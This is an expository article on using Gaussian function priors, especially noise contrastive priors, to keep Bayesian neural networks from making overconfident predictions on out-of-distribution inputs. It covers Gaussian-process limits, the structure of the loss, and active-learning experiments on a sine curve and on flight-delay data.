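# Gaussian Function Priors for Preventing Overconfident Out-of-Distribution Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks

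## Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs, and priors on weights or functions

A neural network computes a function from inputs to predictions, and its many adjustable numbers, called weights, determine which function it is. Ordinary training settles on a single setting of the weights. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) instead keeps a probability distribution over the weights, and therefore over functions, so each prediction comes with a measure of its uncertainty. The distribution starts as a prior, which describes what the modeller believes before seeing any data. Most BNNs have their prior on the weights. A Gaussian function prior is a Gaussian distribution over the network's outputs, and researchers use it to keep predictions uncertain where there are no training data.

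Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, set up a small regression task that shows why anyone would want this. The true curve is a sine wave with a slight slope, and the noise around it grows towards higher inputs. Training points are available only inside two bands of the input axis, while the test covers everything outside them. An ordinary network with two layers of 200 units, which outputs a mean and a noise level for every input, drew narrow error bars in the regions where it had no data at all. A BNN with the usual prior on its weights did somewhat better on the test scores, but it too was overconfident outside the bands. (In this BNN only the weights of the output layer had a distribution, so part of the blame may lie with the cut-down model and not with the prior.)

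An ordinary network can make confident errors on unfamiliar inputs because training minimises its average error over inputs from the training distribution, which does not constrain its error bars anywhere else. Its predictions between the bands are a by-product of how it fitted the data inside them. For classifiers built from rectified linear units (ReLU), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, researchers have proved that confidence can approach certainty far from the data.

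### Terms for uncertainty, and ways to score it

Inputs like those outside the two bands are out-of-distribution (OOD). D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, count an input as OOD if it is unlikely under the distribution that produced the training inputs, or lies outside that distribution's support, the region where it puts any probability. They also point out that there is no universal mathematical definition of OOD, and that no detection method can come with a guarantee without one. The lack of a definition hardly matters in one dimension with two bands, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a photograph of a familiar animal in an odd setting is a new kind of input.

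Epistemic uncertainty is missing knowledge about the function, which more data in the right places could remove. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outputs, as when a photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell what is in it, and more data does not remove it. In the task above, uncertainty about the curve between the bands is epistemic and the growing scatter is aleatoric. The ordinary network has a term only for the scatter, so it cannot represent uncertainty about the curve. The distinction matters in active learning, where a program chooses which points to label next, because a label is most useful where epistemic uncertainty is high and noise is low.

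A common score for predictions with error bars is the negative log predictive density (NLPD) on test data. For a Gaussian prediction with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, and a true value $y$, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi s^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2s^2}.$$

A lower score is better. If a prediction misses by 1, the score is about 1.4 with a standard deviation of 1 and about 48.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a few confident errors can greatly worsen the average. Two other measures are commonly used to test only whether the uncertainty separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, and 0.5 is chance level. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better.

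### From prior to prediction in a Bayesian neural network

Write $w$ for all the weights and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)$ measures how well a setting of the weights explains the data. Bayes' theorem combines it with the prior $p(w)$ into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data have come in:

$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}.$$

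A prediction at a new input $x_*$ then averages over every setting of the weights, each in proportion to its posterior probability. The result is the predictive distribution:

$$p(y_*\mid x_*,\mathcal{D}) = \int p(y_*\mid x_*,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw.$$

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) describes this as an ensemble of infinitely many networks. Epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement among them. Researchers use BNNs on unfamiliar inputs in the hope that the plausible networks agree where there are data and disagree where there are none.

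The default prior gives every weight an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\gamma^2$. Its negative logarithm is, up to a constant, $\lVert w\rVert^2/2\gamma^2$, which is the weight-decay penalty. Training a network with weight decay therefore searches for the peak of a Bayesian posterior, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) setting, and discards the rest of the distribution.

Nobody can compute the full posterior exactly for a deep network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method, approaches it given enough time, as Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, note, but it is expensive. Variational inference is cheaper. It picks a simple family of distributions $q(w)$ and searches for the member closest to the posterior, with closeness measured by the KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p]=\mathbb{E}_q[\log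 q-\log p]$. This quantity is zero when the two distributions coincide and infinite when $q$ puts probability where $p$ puts none. The search cannot use the posterior directly, since $p(\mathcal{D})$ is unknown, so it maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

$$\mathcal{L}(q)=\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)]-\mathrm{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)].$$

The first term rewards a good fit to the data, and the second penalizes departure from the prior. The bound $\mathcal{L}(q)$ and the divergence from $q$ to the posterior add up to $\log p(\mathcal{D})$, which does not depend on $q$, so raising the bound brings $q$ closer to the posterior.

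Bayes by Backprop, the method of Blundell and colleagues, is the standard way to do this for networks, and the BNN in the two-band experiment used it. Each weight gets its own independent Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. At every training step the program draws standard Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, sets $w=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$, runs the network with those weights, and passes the gradient of the bound back to $\mu$ and $\sigma$. This only doubles the number of parameters. Blundell and colleagues offered the method partly as a way to express uncertainty in regions with little or no data, though the prior they proposed was a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian rather than a single Gaussian. They kept that prior fixed during training because they found that fitting its parameters to the data made results worse.

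The Laplace approximation starts from a network that somebody has already trained. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, lay it out in three steps: find the MAP weights by ordinary training, fit a Gaussian around them, and predict with that Gaussian. If $L(w)$ is the training loss including weight decay, then

$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\approx\mathcal{N}(w_{\text{MAP}},\Sigma),\qquad \Sigma=\left(\nabla^2_w L\,\big|_{w_{\text{MAP}}}\right)^{-1}.$$

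The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, measures curvature. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply, because the data constrain the weights there, and as wide as the prior in directions that the data leave flat. For a million weights the Hessian has $10^{12}$ entries, so *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) identifies choosing a tractable substitute as the main difficulty. Common substitutes keep only the diagonal, factorise the matrix layer by layer, or treat only the last layer as uncertain. Prediction often also uses linearisation, which replaces the network with its first-order expansion around $w_{\text{MAP}}$. The outputs are then Gaussian with variance $J\Sigma J^{\top}$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, evaluated at the given input. The approximation is applied after training, so it suits existing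 networks, and newer software such as *laplax* (2025) still presents it as a way to turn standard networks into BNNs.

### What a prior on weights implies about outputs

Both approximations take the prior on the weights as given. Neal (1994) had already noted in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* that such a prior "has no obvious relation to our prior knowledge". Three decades later, the problem largely remains. *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels* (2025) attributes the popularity of independent zero-mean Gaussians to the difficulty of working out what any weight prior implies about the network's output.

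One obstacle is that many settings of the weights give the same function. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections does not change the output, and a single layer of 100 units has 100! orderings, roughly $10^{158}$. With the tanh activation, flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a unit also changes nothing. With ReLU, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the function the same, but a Gaussian prior gives the two settings different probabilities. No individual weight corresponds to a property of the function. Hafner and colleagues conclude that a belief like "be very uncertain on examples unlike these" is hard to express as a distribution over weights.

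The standard Gaussian is not a neutral choice either. Fortuin (2021) points out in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* that in high dimensions it puts nearly all the probability on a thin spherical shell. For example, a million independent weights with variance 1 form a vector whose length is close to 1,000, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Using this prior therefore means assuming a great deal about the length of the weight vector, and hardly anyone who uses it actually believes that assumption.

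The implied prior over functions also changes with the size of the network. In a network with one hidden layer and output weights of variance 1, the output is a sum over hidden units, so going from 100 units to 10,000 multiplies its prior standard deviation by about ten unless the modeller shrinks the weight variance to compensate. Depth also changes the prior. In *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020) drew weights from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ for tanh networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers and plotted the resulting functions, which flattened towards horizontal lines as depth increased. A modeller who adds layers to gain flexibility therefore unintentionally adopts a prior belief that the function is nearly constant.

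Changing the number of hidden layers can also change the predictions. In *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019) fitted Bayes by Backprop to 20 points from the curve $y=x^3$, using networks with one, two, three and five hidden layers of 100 units. The means and error bars differed drastically. The prior could be the cause, but so could variational inference, which gets harder as networks grow. Sun and colleagues mention both causes, and the plots cannot separate them, which weakens the evidence against the prior.

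Fortuin reports the view that the default standard Gaussian prior on weights is good enough, and that modellers should express their assumptions through the architecture instead, for example by using convolutions for images. Early studies on small networks found no conclusive evidence against this prior. The cold posterior effect later cast doubt on it. Raising the posterior to a power $1/T$ with $T<1$ makes it sharper than Bayes' theorem prescribes, yet this often improves the predictions of deep networks, which should not happen if the prior and likelihood are right. Some heavy-tailed and correlated priors reduce the effect, which suggests that the standard Gaussian is part of the problem. This supports looking for a better prior, but not specifically a Gaussian prior on functions. A Gaussian prior on functions is attractive because people can see the assumptions it encodes, but Tran and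 colleagues, who advocate it, concede that no theory shows it must be superior.

### Gaussian processes

The usual way to write down a Gaussian belief about a function is a Gaussian process (GP): a collection of random variables, one for each possible input, any finite number of which are jointly Gaussian. Two ingredients specify it completely. The mean function gives the expected output at each input, and modellers often set it to zero. The kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the outputs at two inputs, that is, how much knowing one reveals about the other. The most common choice is the RBF kernel, also called the squared exponential:

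$$k(x,x')=\alpha^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Here $\alpha^2$ is the prior variance and $\ell$ is the length scale, roughly the distance over which the function can change appreciably. Some papers, including Tran and colleagues', omit the 2, so their length scales are larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ for the same kernel. Both $\alpha^2$ and $\ell$ have a plain meaning in terms of the function, unlike the weight variance of a deep network.

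Inference is exact when the observation noise is Gaussian. *Regression*, the second chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), derives the formulas. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, $k_*$ the vector of kernel values between the training inputs and a new input $x_*$, $y$ the vector of observed outputs, and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. With a zero prior mean, the posterior at $x_*$ has

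$$\text{mean}=k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y,\qquad \text{variance}=k(x_*,x_*)-k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_*.$$

The posterior variance is the prior variance minus a term for the information gained from the data. It depends on where the training inputs lie, but not on the observed outputs.

An example with one training point shows how this behaves. Suppose the prior variance and length scale are 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and the observed output is 2. At distance $d$ from the training point, the kernel value is $e^{-d^2/2}$, so the posterior variance is $1-e^{-d^2}/1.01$ and the posterior mean is $2e^{-d^2/2}/1.01$.

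| Distance from the training point | Posterior mean | Posterior variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.9999 | 1.00 |

The error bars are narrow at the data and widen within a couple of length scales of it, without a separate method for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The networks in the two-band experiment did not behave this way.

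But the variance rises only to the prior level. At distance 3 and at distance 300 alike, the prediction is about 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value there is 10, the model is wrong by ten standard deviations, and is as confidently wrong as a poorly behaved network. The protection therefore depends on how well the modeller guessed the scale of the function.

The predictive mean returns to the prior mean. The observation of 2 has lost nearly all its influence by distance 3, and a steady upward trend in a larger data set would fade in the same way. This can be desirable in a classifier, where scores that return to zero for every class give equal probabilities, a reasonable prediction for an input unlike any seen before. In regression, however, it can replace a sensible extrapolation with an arbitrary constant.

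The length scale determines how quickly the predictive variance grows away from the data. Rasmussen and Williams generated data from a GP with $\ell=1$ and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then refitted them with the wrong length scale. With $\ell=0.3$, the error bars grew rapidly just outside the data points, and the fitted noise fell to 0.00005. With $\ell=3$, the fitted curve varied too slowly to follow the data, and the noise estimate rose to 0.89 to account for the difference. In the one-point example, a length scale of 3 would make the variance at distance 3 equal to 0.64 instead of 0.9999. Whether an input counts as unfamiliar therefore depends partly on the assumed length scale and, for a distance-based kernel, on how the modeller measures distance.

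### Wide networks tend to Gaussian processes

GPs and BNNs are more closely related than they look. Neal (1994), in the technical report *Priors for Infinite Networks*, showed that a Gaussian prior on the output weights of a network with one hidden layer turns into a GP prior over functions as the layer grows without limit. Write the network with $H$ hidden units as

$$f(x)=b+\sum_{j=1}^{H}v_j\,\phi(u_j\cdot x+c_j),$$

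where $\phi$ is the activation function, and give each output weight $v_j$ the variance $\sigma_v^2/H$ and the output bias $b$ the variance $\sigma_b^2$. The units have independent random weights, so the sum consists of $H$ independent terms with the same distribution, and the central limit theorem makes it Gaussian for large $H$. The same argument applies jointly to the outputs at any finite set of inputs, which is the definition of a GP. The division by $H$ keeps the variance from blowing up. The limiting kernel is

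$$k(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_v^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u\cdot x+c)\,\phi(u\cdot x'+c)\big],$$

with the average taken over the prior on the first-layer weights. Neal's argument established that the limit exists. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks* (1997), worked out the kernel for particular activation functions, and Williams (1998), in *Computation with Infinite Neural Networks*, remarked on the odd consequence that Bayesian prediction may be easier with an infinite network than with a finite one. The weights need not even be Gaussian. Independent priors with finite variance lead to the same kind of limit, and *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes* (2026) gives a recent general treatment under mild conditions.

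Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the result to deep networks by letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another. Each layer's kernel follows from the one below:

$$K^{l}(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(z)\,\phi(z')\big],$$

where $(z,z')$ is a Gaussian pair with the covariance that the previous layer's kernel assigns to $x$ and $x'$. In practice the layers of a network grow together, and that case needs a harder proof, since at any finite width the inputs to the second layer are only approximately Gaussian. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, supplied one that covers all the common activation functions. The correspondence survives training in the Bayesian sense as well: *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) cites a proof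 that the exact posterior of a wide BNN converges to the posterior of the matching GP.

A weight prior on a wide network is therefore also a function prior, whose kernel $K$ depends on the network's depth, activation function, and weight and bias variances. One can choose all of these without ever examining the kernel. The recursion also explains the horizontal lines in Tran and colleagues' plots. Lee and colleagues show that for ReLU networks, and for tanh networks with moderate weight variance, the kernel approaches a constant as layers are added. Every pair of outputs becomes perfectly correlated, so the sampled functions are flat. Sun and colleagues observe that finding an architecture that produces a desired kernel is much harder than deriving the kernel from an architecture. Kernels from common architectures also need not resemble the RBF kernel, and D'Angelo and Henning found that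 their uncertainty often fails to follow the data.

To test how well the limit describes networks of ordinary size, Matthews and colleagues compared exact GP inference with careful sampling from finite BNNs on six data sets and found close agreement on five. The problems were small because the sampling is slow. They advised anyone proposing a Bayesian deep learning method to routinely compare it with the corresponding GP.

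### Why exact Gaussian processes do not replace networks

A GP could replace the network, since it has the desired behaviour and exact formulas, but the first obstacle is the amount of computation. The formulas require solving a linear system with the $n\times n$ matrix $K+\sigma^2I$, where $n$ is the number of training points, and the work grows as $n^3$. In 2006 Rasmussen and Williams found a robot-arm data set with 44,484 training points too large for the exact method and used an approximation with a subset of 4,096. Hardware has since improved, and Lee and colleagues ran exact inference on 50,000 images about a decade later, but ten times the data still takes a thousand times the work. The flight-delay data that Hafner and colleagues used have 700,000 training examples, so the matrix would have 490 billion entries and take up close to four terabytes at standard precision. Approximate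 GPs summarise the data with a smaller set of points, at some loss of accuracy.

The other obstacle is that a GP with a fixed kernel does not learn features. A network adjusts its hidden layers to the task, so it can place two photographs of the same object close together even when their pixels are very different, which an RBF kernel on raw pixels cannot do. Fortuin recalls David MacKay's question of whether the field had "thrown the baby out with the bath water" by replacing networks with GPs. Matthews and colleagues list the lack of a hierarchical representation among the drawbacks of GP behaviour.

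Lee and colleagues have evidence against overstating this. On the image data set CIFAR-10, with 45,000 training images, their best ReLU-based GP reached 55.7% accuracy, compared with 53.1% for the best fully connected ReLU network they trained. The GP's uncertainty also tracked its errors closely. But convolutional networks are far more accurate than either model on CIFAR-10. The test images also came from the same source as the training images, so the result does not show how the uncertainty behaves on unfamiliar images.

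A Gaussian function prior on a neural network aims to combine the strengths of the network and the GP. The network remains the model, so it still learns features and can train on small batches of data, while the GP supplies only the prior. Since no program can compare the network with the prior at every input, most methods compare them at a finite set of inputs called measurement points, or context points. For example, *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) keeps the ordinary weight prior for a network that models how ships move, and adds a GP prior on the network's outputs at measurement points meant to represent the region that typical trajectories visit. Away from these points, the GP affects the network's outputs only indirectly, through weights that determine the outputs at all inputs, so the choice of points becomes part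 of the prior.

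## Noise contrastive priors: wide predictions at perturbed inputs

Hafner and colleagues get their measurement points by adding random noise to the training inputs. An extra term in the training loss penalises the network unless it predicts a wide Gaussian at each perturbed input. They call the method a noise contrastive prior (NCP), after noise contrastive estimation, an older technique that uses random noise to represent everything that is not data. NCP needs no kernel or large matrix, and it works with any network that can output an uncertainty.

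Ideally, one would sample OOD inputs uniformly from the whole input space or from the part without data. For unbounded continuous inputs, neither option is well defined, because a uniform density over an infinite region cannot integrate to one. Perturbed training inputs are easy to produce, and some fall just outside the data.

### The input prior, the output prior and the loss

The input prior generates the perturbed inputs. For continuous features it adds Gaussian noise, $\tilde x=x+\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_x^2 I)$, and for categorical ones it switches some values at random. The output prior is the belief about the output at $\tilde x$, a Gaussian $\mathcal N(\mu_y,\sigma_y^2)$ with a large $\sigma_y$. If $p_w(y\mid x)$ is the network's prediction with weights $w$, training minimises

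$$\mathcal L(w)=-\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\big[\log p_w(y\mid x)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{\tilde x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathcal N(\mu_y,\sigma_y^2)\,\big\|\,p_w(\cdot\mid\tilde x)\big]\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary fit to the data, and $\gamma$ sets how much the prior counts against it.

Setting $\mu_y=0$ would make zero the default prediction away from the data, as in a GP with zero mean. Hafner and colleagues instead set $\mu_y=y$, the true label of the training point they perturbed. This resembles data augmentation, which trains a network to predict the right label from a distorted input. The error bars widen outside the data, but the mean still extends what the network has learned instead of dropping to an arbitrary constant.

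Several training points, each with its own label, could have produced the same perturbed input $\tilde x$. The Gaussian that minimises the average divergence at $\tilde x$ has the weighted mean of those labels as its mean, and its variance is $\sigma_y^2$ plus their weighted variance, where nearer points get more weight. For example, if two equally near points have labels 0 and 2 and $\sigma_y=1$, this Gaussian has mean 1 and variance 2. The prior term alone would therefore train the network to predict a weighted average of nearby labels, with wide error bars.

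Some of the perturbed inputs land among the training data. Their density is a sum of Gaussians centred on the training points, so most of them land there if the noise is small compared with the extent of the data. In that region the likelihood favours narrow predictions and the prior favours wide ones, so the predicted width is a compromise that depends on $\gamma$, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$.

### What the direction of the divergence costs

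The KL divergence is not symmetric, and the loss has the prior on the left. For two Gaussians with the same mean, a prior standard deviation of 1 and a predicted standard deviation of $s$, the two directions are

$$\mathrm{KL}[\text{prior}\,\|\,\text{model}]=\log s+\frac{1}{2s^2}-\frac12,\qquad \mathrm{KL}[\text{model}\,\|\,\text{prior}]=-\log s+\frac{s^2}{2}-\frac12.$$

| Predicted standard deviation | Prior on the left (as in the loss) | Model on the left |
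|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 47.2 |

When a prediction is ten times too narrow, the loss is about 47 in the direction that Hafner and colleagues use and about 1.8 in the other, which is the usual one in variational inference. When a prediction is ten times too wide, the two values swap. The direction they chose therefore suits a method meant to prevent overconfidence. The slopes differ even more. At $s=0.1$, the loss falls at a rate of 990 per unit of $s$ in the first direction and 9.9 in the second, so gradient descent widens a narrow prediction much more strongly in the first.

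Hafner and colleagues nevertheless report that the direction of the divergence made no significant difference in preliminary experiments, and they leave further study to future work. The two observations are compatible because both divergences reach zero at the same prediction, so a network that can match the prior at the perturbed inputs learns the same prediction there either way. The direction should matter more where the likelihood prevents a match, or early in training.

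### The Bayesian version

The loss above trains a single setting of the weights. In the BNN version, the network has a shared body that computes features $h(x)$, and two outputs on top of it. One output gives the noise level $\sigma^2(x)$ and has ordinary weights. The other gives the mean, $\mu(x)=v^{\top}h(x)$, and only its weights $v$ have a distribution $q(v)$. If $q(v)$ is Gaussian with mean $m$ and covariance $S$, then

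$$q(\mu(x))=\mathcal N\big(m^{\top}h(x),\;h(x)^{\top}S\,h(x)\big),$$

so the epistemic uncertainty has a closed form, and so does its divergence from the prior. The training objective becomes

$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb E_{q(v)}\big[\log p(y\mid x,v)\big]+\mathbb E_{\tilde x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathcal N(y,\sigma_\mu^2)\,\big\|\,q(\mu(\tilde x))\big]\Big].$$

The prior now applies only to the mean, so it raises epistemic uncertainty without constraining the noise estimate, which matters when choosing new data.

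The fit term is the same as in Bayes by Backprop, but the KL divergence is on the output instead of the weights. Hafner and colleagues see a practical advantage in this. A divergence on independent weights is a sum with one term per weight, so training can return many weights to their priors one at a time, and those weights then contribute nothing to the fit. A divergence on the output is zero only if the whole prediction matches the wide prior, which would ruin the fit.

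The work on noise contrastive priors also includes a model with no distribution over its weights. This model has an extra output for the probability that an input is OOD, trained with real inputs labeled as in-distribution and perturbed ones as OOD. Its prediction mixes the network's Gaussian with a fixed wide Gaussian, whose share of the mixture is that probability.

### Swapping a divergence on weights for one on outputs

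The appendix derives the objective from the ELBO by replacing $\mathrm{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)]$ with the divergence between the output distributions. Hafner and colleagues say that this replacement is exact only if the map from weights to functions is continuous and one-to-one. Neural networks don't meet this condition because of their weight symmetries. The derivation also gives a divergence with the model's distribution as the first argument, the reverse of the one used in training.

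The symmetries account for only part of the gap. The loss compares outputs at one perturbed input at a time, and each output reduces a whole layer of weights to one number. Passing two distributions through the same function cannot increase the KL divergence between them, so the output divergence is at most as large as the weight divergence it replaces. Subtracting a smaller penalty gives a larger objective, which is no longer guaranteed to stay below the log probability of the data. There may also be no weight prior that produces the chosen Gaussian at every perturbed input.

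The objective as Hafner and colleagues write it also weights the prior unusually, because every training example adds its own perturbed copy and its own prior term. The prior therefore keeps the same weight relative to the data with ten examples or 700,000. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the log likelihood is a sum over all the data and the prior enters once, so its influence fades as data accumulate. Keeping the prior's relative weight constant may well help the model stay uncertain outside the data, but it makes the method closer to a regulariser with a Bayesian motivation than to an approximation of a particular posterior.

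### Does uncertainty spread outward from the boundary?

Gaussian noise rarely goes far. In one dimension, fewer than 3 perturbed inputs in 1,000 land more than three standard deviations from where they started, so the prior term constrains a margin around the data and hardly anything beyond it. The method relies on a hypothesis that Hafner and colleagues state explicitly: high uncertainty near the boundary of the training distribution is enough, because it will propagate to the entire OOD space. (How to choose the points at which to enforce a prior is a problem for nearly all function-space methods.)

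They cite their own plots and *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) in support. The 2017 paper trained classifiers to give uniform class probabilities on artificial OOD points. It found that more points were needed when they were spread over a large space, and recommended points near the data. It offers an "underlying intuition" that the effect of these nearby points "might propagate" further out.

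Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested the intuition and found that it failed. Their data were two Gaussian clusters in the plane, centred at $(-10,0)$ and $(10,0)$. They trained a ReLU classifier with two layers of 500 units to be uncertain at points closely surrounding the clusters, then tested it across a square extending 50 units from the origin in each direction. The classifier made highly confident predictions at many points far from the clusters. With sigmoid activations, the failure was milder.

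This happens because a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear in each, and the outermost regions extend to infinity. Along a ray into one of them, the class score with the steepest slope eventually outgrows the others, and the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, gives that class a probability approaching 1. Only an exact tie between the steepest slopes prevents this, and training near the boundary does nothing to produce ties. Two changes worked in two dimensions. The first spread the artificial points over the whole square, which is feasible only when a finite sample can represent the OOD region. The second kept the points near the boundary but gave them their own "reject" class. The network then tended to assign the outer regions to that class, though Vernekar and colleagues could not prove that it always would.

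This refutes the hypothesis as a general principle, but it does not directly apply to the regression networks of Hafner and colleagues. Their features come from leaky ReLUs, which let a small fraction of negative inputs through, and these features are also linear far from the data. The variance $h(x)^{\top}S\,h(x)$ therefore generally grows with the square of the distance, and the error bars grow with the distance. Raising $S$ near the boundary should then raise the uncertainty further out as well. No similar argument covers a gap between two groups of data, where the features need not grow, but the NCP models did become uncertain between the bands in the one-dimensional plots. The alternative model with an OOD output resembles a reject class, so the experiments of Vernekar and colleagues somewhat support it.

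### Learning a curve from chosen points

The main experiments use active learning, and the first is the sine curve with two bands of available data. Each run started with 10 labels and added one every 1,000 epochs. The networks picked new points at random with probability proportional to

$$\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{Var}[q(\mu(x))]}{\sigma^2(x)}\right)^{2},$$

which favours inputs where epistemic uncertainty is large relative to the noise. A point whose epistemic variance is four times the noise variance is about six times as likely to be chosen as one where the two are equal.

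Over 20 random seeds, test error and NLPD fell during learning for both models with an NCP. Bayes by Backprop and the ordinary network overfitted early, when they had few labels, and selected less informative points. A second set of runs, with 5 seeds, varied the input noise. Bayes by Backprop averaged an NLPD of 10.29 in these runs, with a standard deviation of 8.05 between seeds, and the ordinary network averaged $1.3\times10^8$. A prediction that missed by 1 with a predicted standard deviation of 0.00006 would have about the same NLPD as the ordinary network. The NCP models did consistently well when the noise variance was at least 0.3 for the BNN and 0.1 for the model with an OOD output.

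In active learning, a network's uncertainty determines which data it collects. An overconfident network gives bad error bars and also collects worse data, which makes its predictions worse. These scores combine both effects, so the experiments show that NCPs help active learning as a whole, but not how much of the gain comes from better error bars on the same data.

### Flight delays, with few labels and with all of them

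The second task is to predict flight delays in minutes from 8 input variables. The 100,000 test flights took place after the 700,000 training flights, so the test distribution differs slightly. Networks with two layers of 50 units started with 10 labels and acquired 10 more every 50 epochs. On the labels already acquired, Bayes by Backprop had about the same NLPD with and without the NCP. On the test set, the models with an NCP did far better than the baselines, whose NLPD diverged. The BNN with an NCP also had the lowest root mean squared error (RMSE).

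Hafner and colleagues repeated this with Gaussian and uniform input noise at ten variances from 0.1 to 1.0. The BNN with an NCP had lower RMSE than the baselines at every setting and the best NLPD at all variances below 0.6. On this task, the noise level therefore needs only rough tuning. They did not report a similar test of $\sigma_y$, which sets how uncertain the network should become.

When larger networks of three layers with 1,000 units were trained on the full training set, with no selection of points, the prior made almost no difference. NLPD was 4.38 with and without it, and RMSE was 24.71 minutes with it and 24.59 without, a difference of about seven seconds. Both models beat the best earlier results in the comparison, 4.89 and 26.57, but plain Bayes by Backprop did so just as well without the prior, so the improvement came from the networks. Hafner and colleagues note that uncertainty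 estimates are unnecessary when there is a large data set similar to the test data, and they present the run as a demonstration that the method scales. The run also shows that the prior did no appreciable harm there, but it provides no evidence that the prior improves predictions when data are plentiful. The test flights were also too similar to the training flights to show how the prior affects predictions for unfamiliar ones.

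Training was less stable in a later application. In *Efficient dataset construction using active learning and uncertainty-aware neural networks*, Ho, Zanisi and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate a relatively fast simulation of turbulence in fusion plasmas, which stood in for slower ones, and used an NCP to decide which simulations to run next. They chose an NCP because ensembles of ordinary networks could be overconfident where training data were sparse, and another kind of uncertainty-aware network had failed to identify gaps in the training set. In early trials, sudden, very large gradients disrupted the NCP training. They attributed this to the KL terms, which they write with the model's distribution as the first argument, so the penalty grows with the square of the prediction's distance from the label.

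Ho and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the Fisher-Rao distance, which is symmetric and grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the two standard deviations when the means agree. For the pair in the first row of the table, it is about 3.3 in either direction. This change and a smoother activation function made training more reliable but did not remove the problem entirely. Over 45 rounds, the data set grew from 100 to 10,000 simulations. The regression networks explained about 75% of the variance on test data, though improvement slowed sooner than expected. Ho and colleagues set the width of the input noise by rough tuning.

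### Stating where outputs should lie

In *Output-Constrained Bayesian Neural Networks*, Yang, Lorch and colleagues (2019) described the work of Hafner and colleagues as specifying a "Gaussian function prior" to counter overconfidence, whereas their own aim was to guide the function to where it should be. Their constraints encode what an expert knows about a region, even one without data, while an NCP needs no knowledge of the subject because it represents ignorance.

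Their method multiplies the usual weight prior by a factor that measures how well the network obeys the constraints $\mathcal C$:

$$p_{\mathcal C}(w)\propto p(w)\,g(w\mid\mathcal C).$$

For a positive constraint in regression, $g$ is a product of Gaussians $\mathcal N(f(x;w);\,y,\sigma_+^2)$ over points sampled from the region where the output should be near $y$. For a negative constraint, $g$ shrinks exponentially with the expected violation of a forbidden region. The positive version resembles an NCP but behaves differently when the Gaussian is wide. A large $\sigma_+$ makes $g$ nearly flat, so it barely changes how wide the predictions are under the weight prior, whereas the divergence in an NCP penalises predictions that are too narrow.

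One test used records of intensive-care patients to predict whether doctors should treat low blood pressure, with the constraint that they should act when mean pressure falls below 65. When Yang and colleagues removed the training examples in that region, the constraint cut violations on test data from 11.7% to 3.9% and left accuracy at about 65%. When they kept those examples, violations hardly changed (13.2% against 12.6%) because the data outweighed the prior.

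In a second test, on human arm movements, negative constraints on joint angles lowered the predicted probability of impossible poses from 18.4% to zero, but the test error rose by about two thirds and the log likelihood of the test data fell from 101 to −684. Neither test measures whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs, which is the purpose of an NCP.
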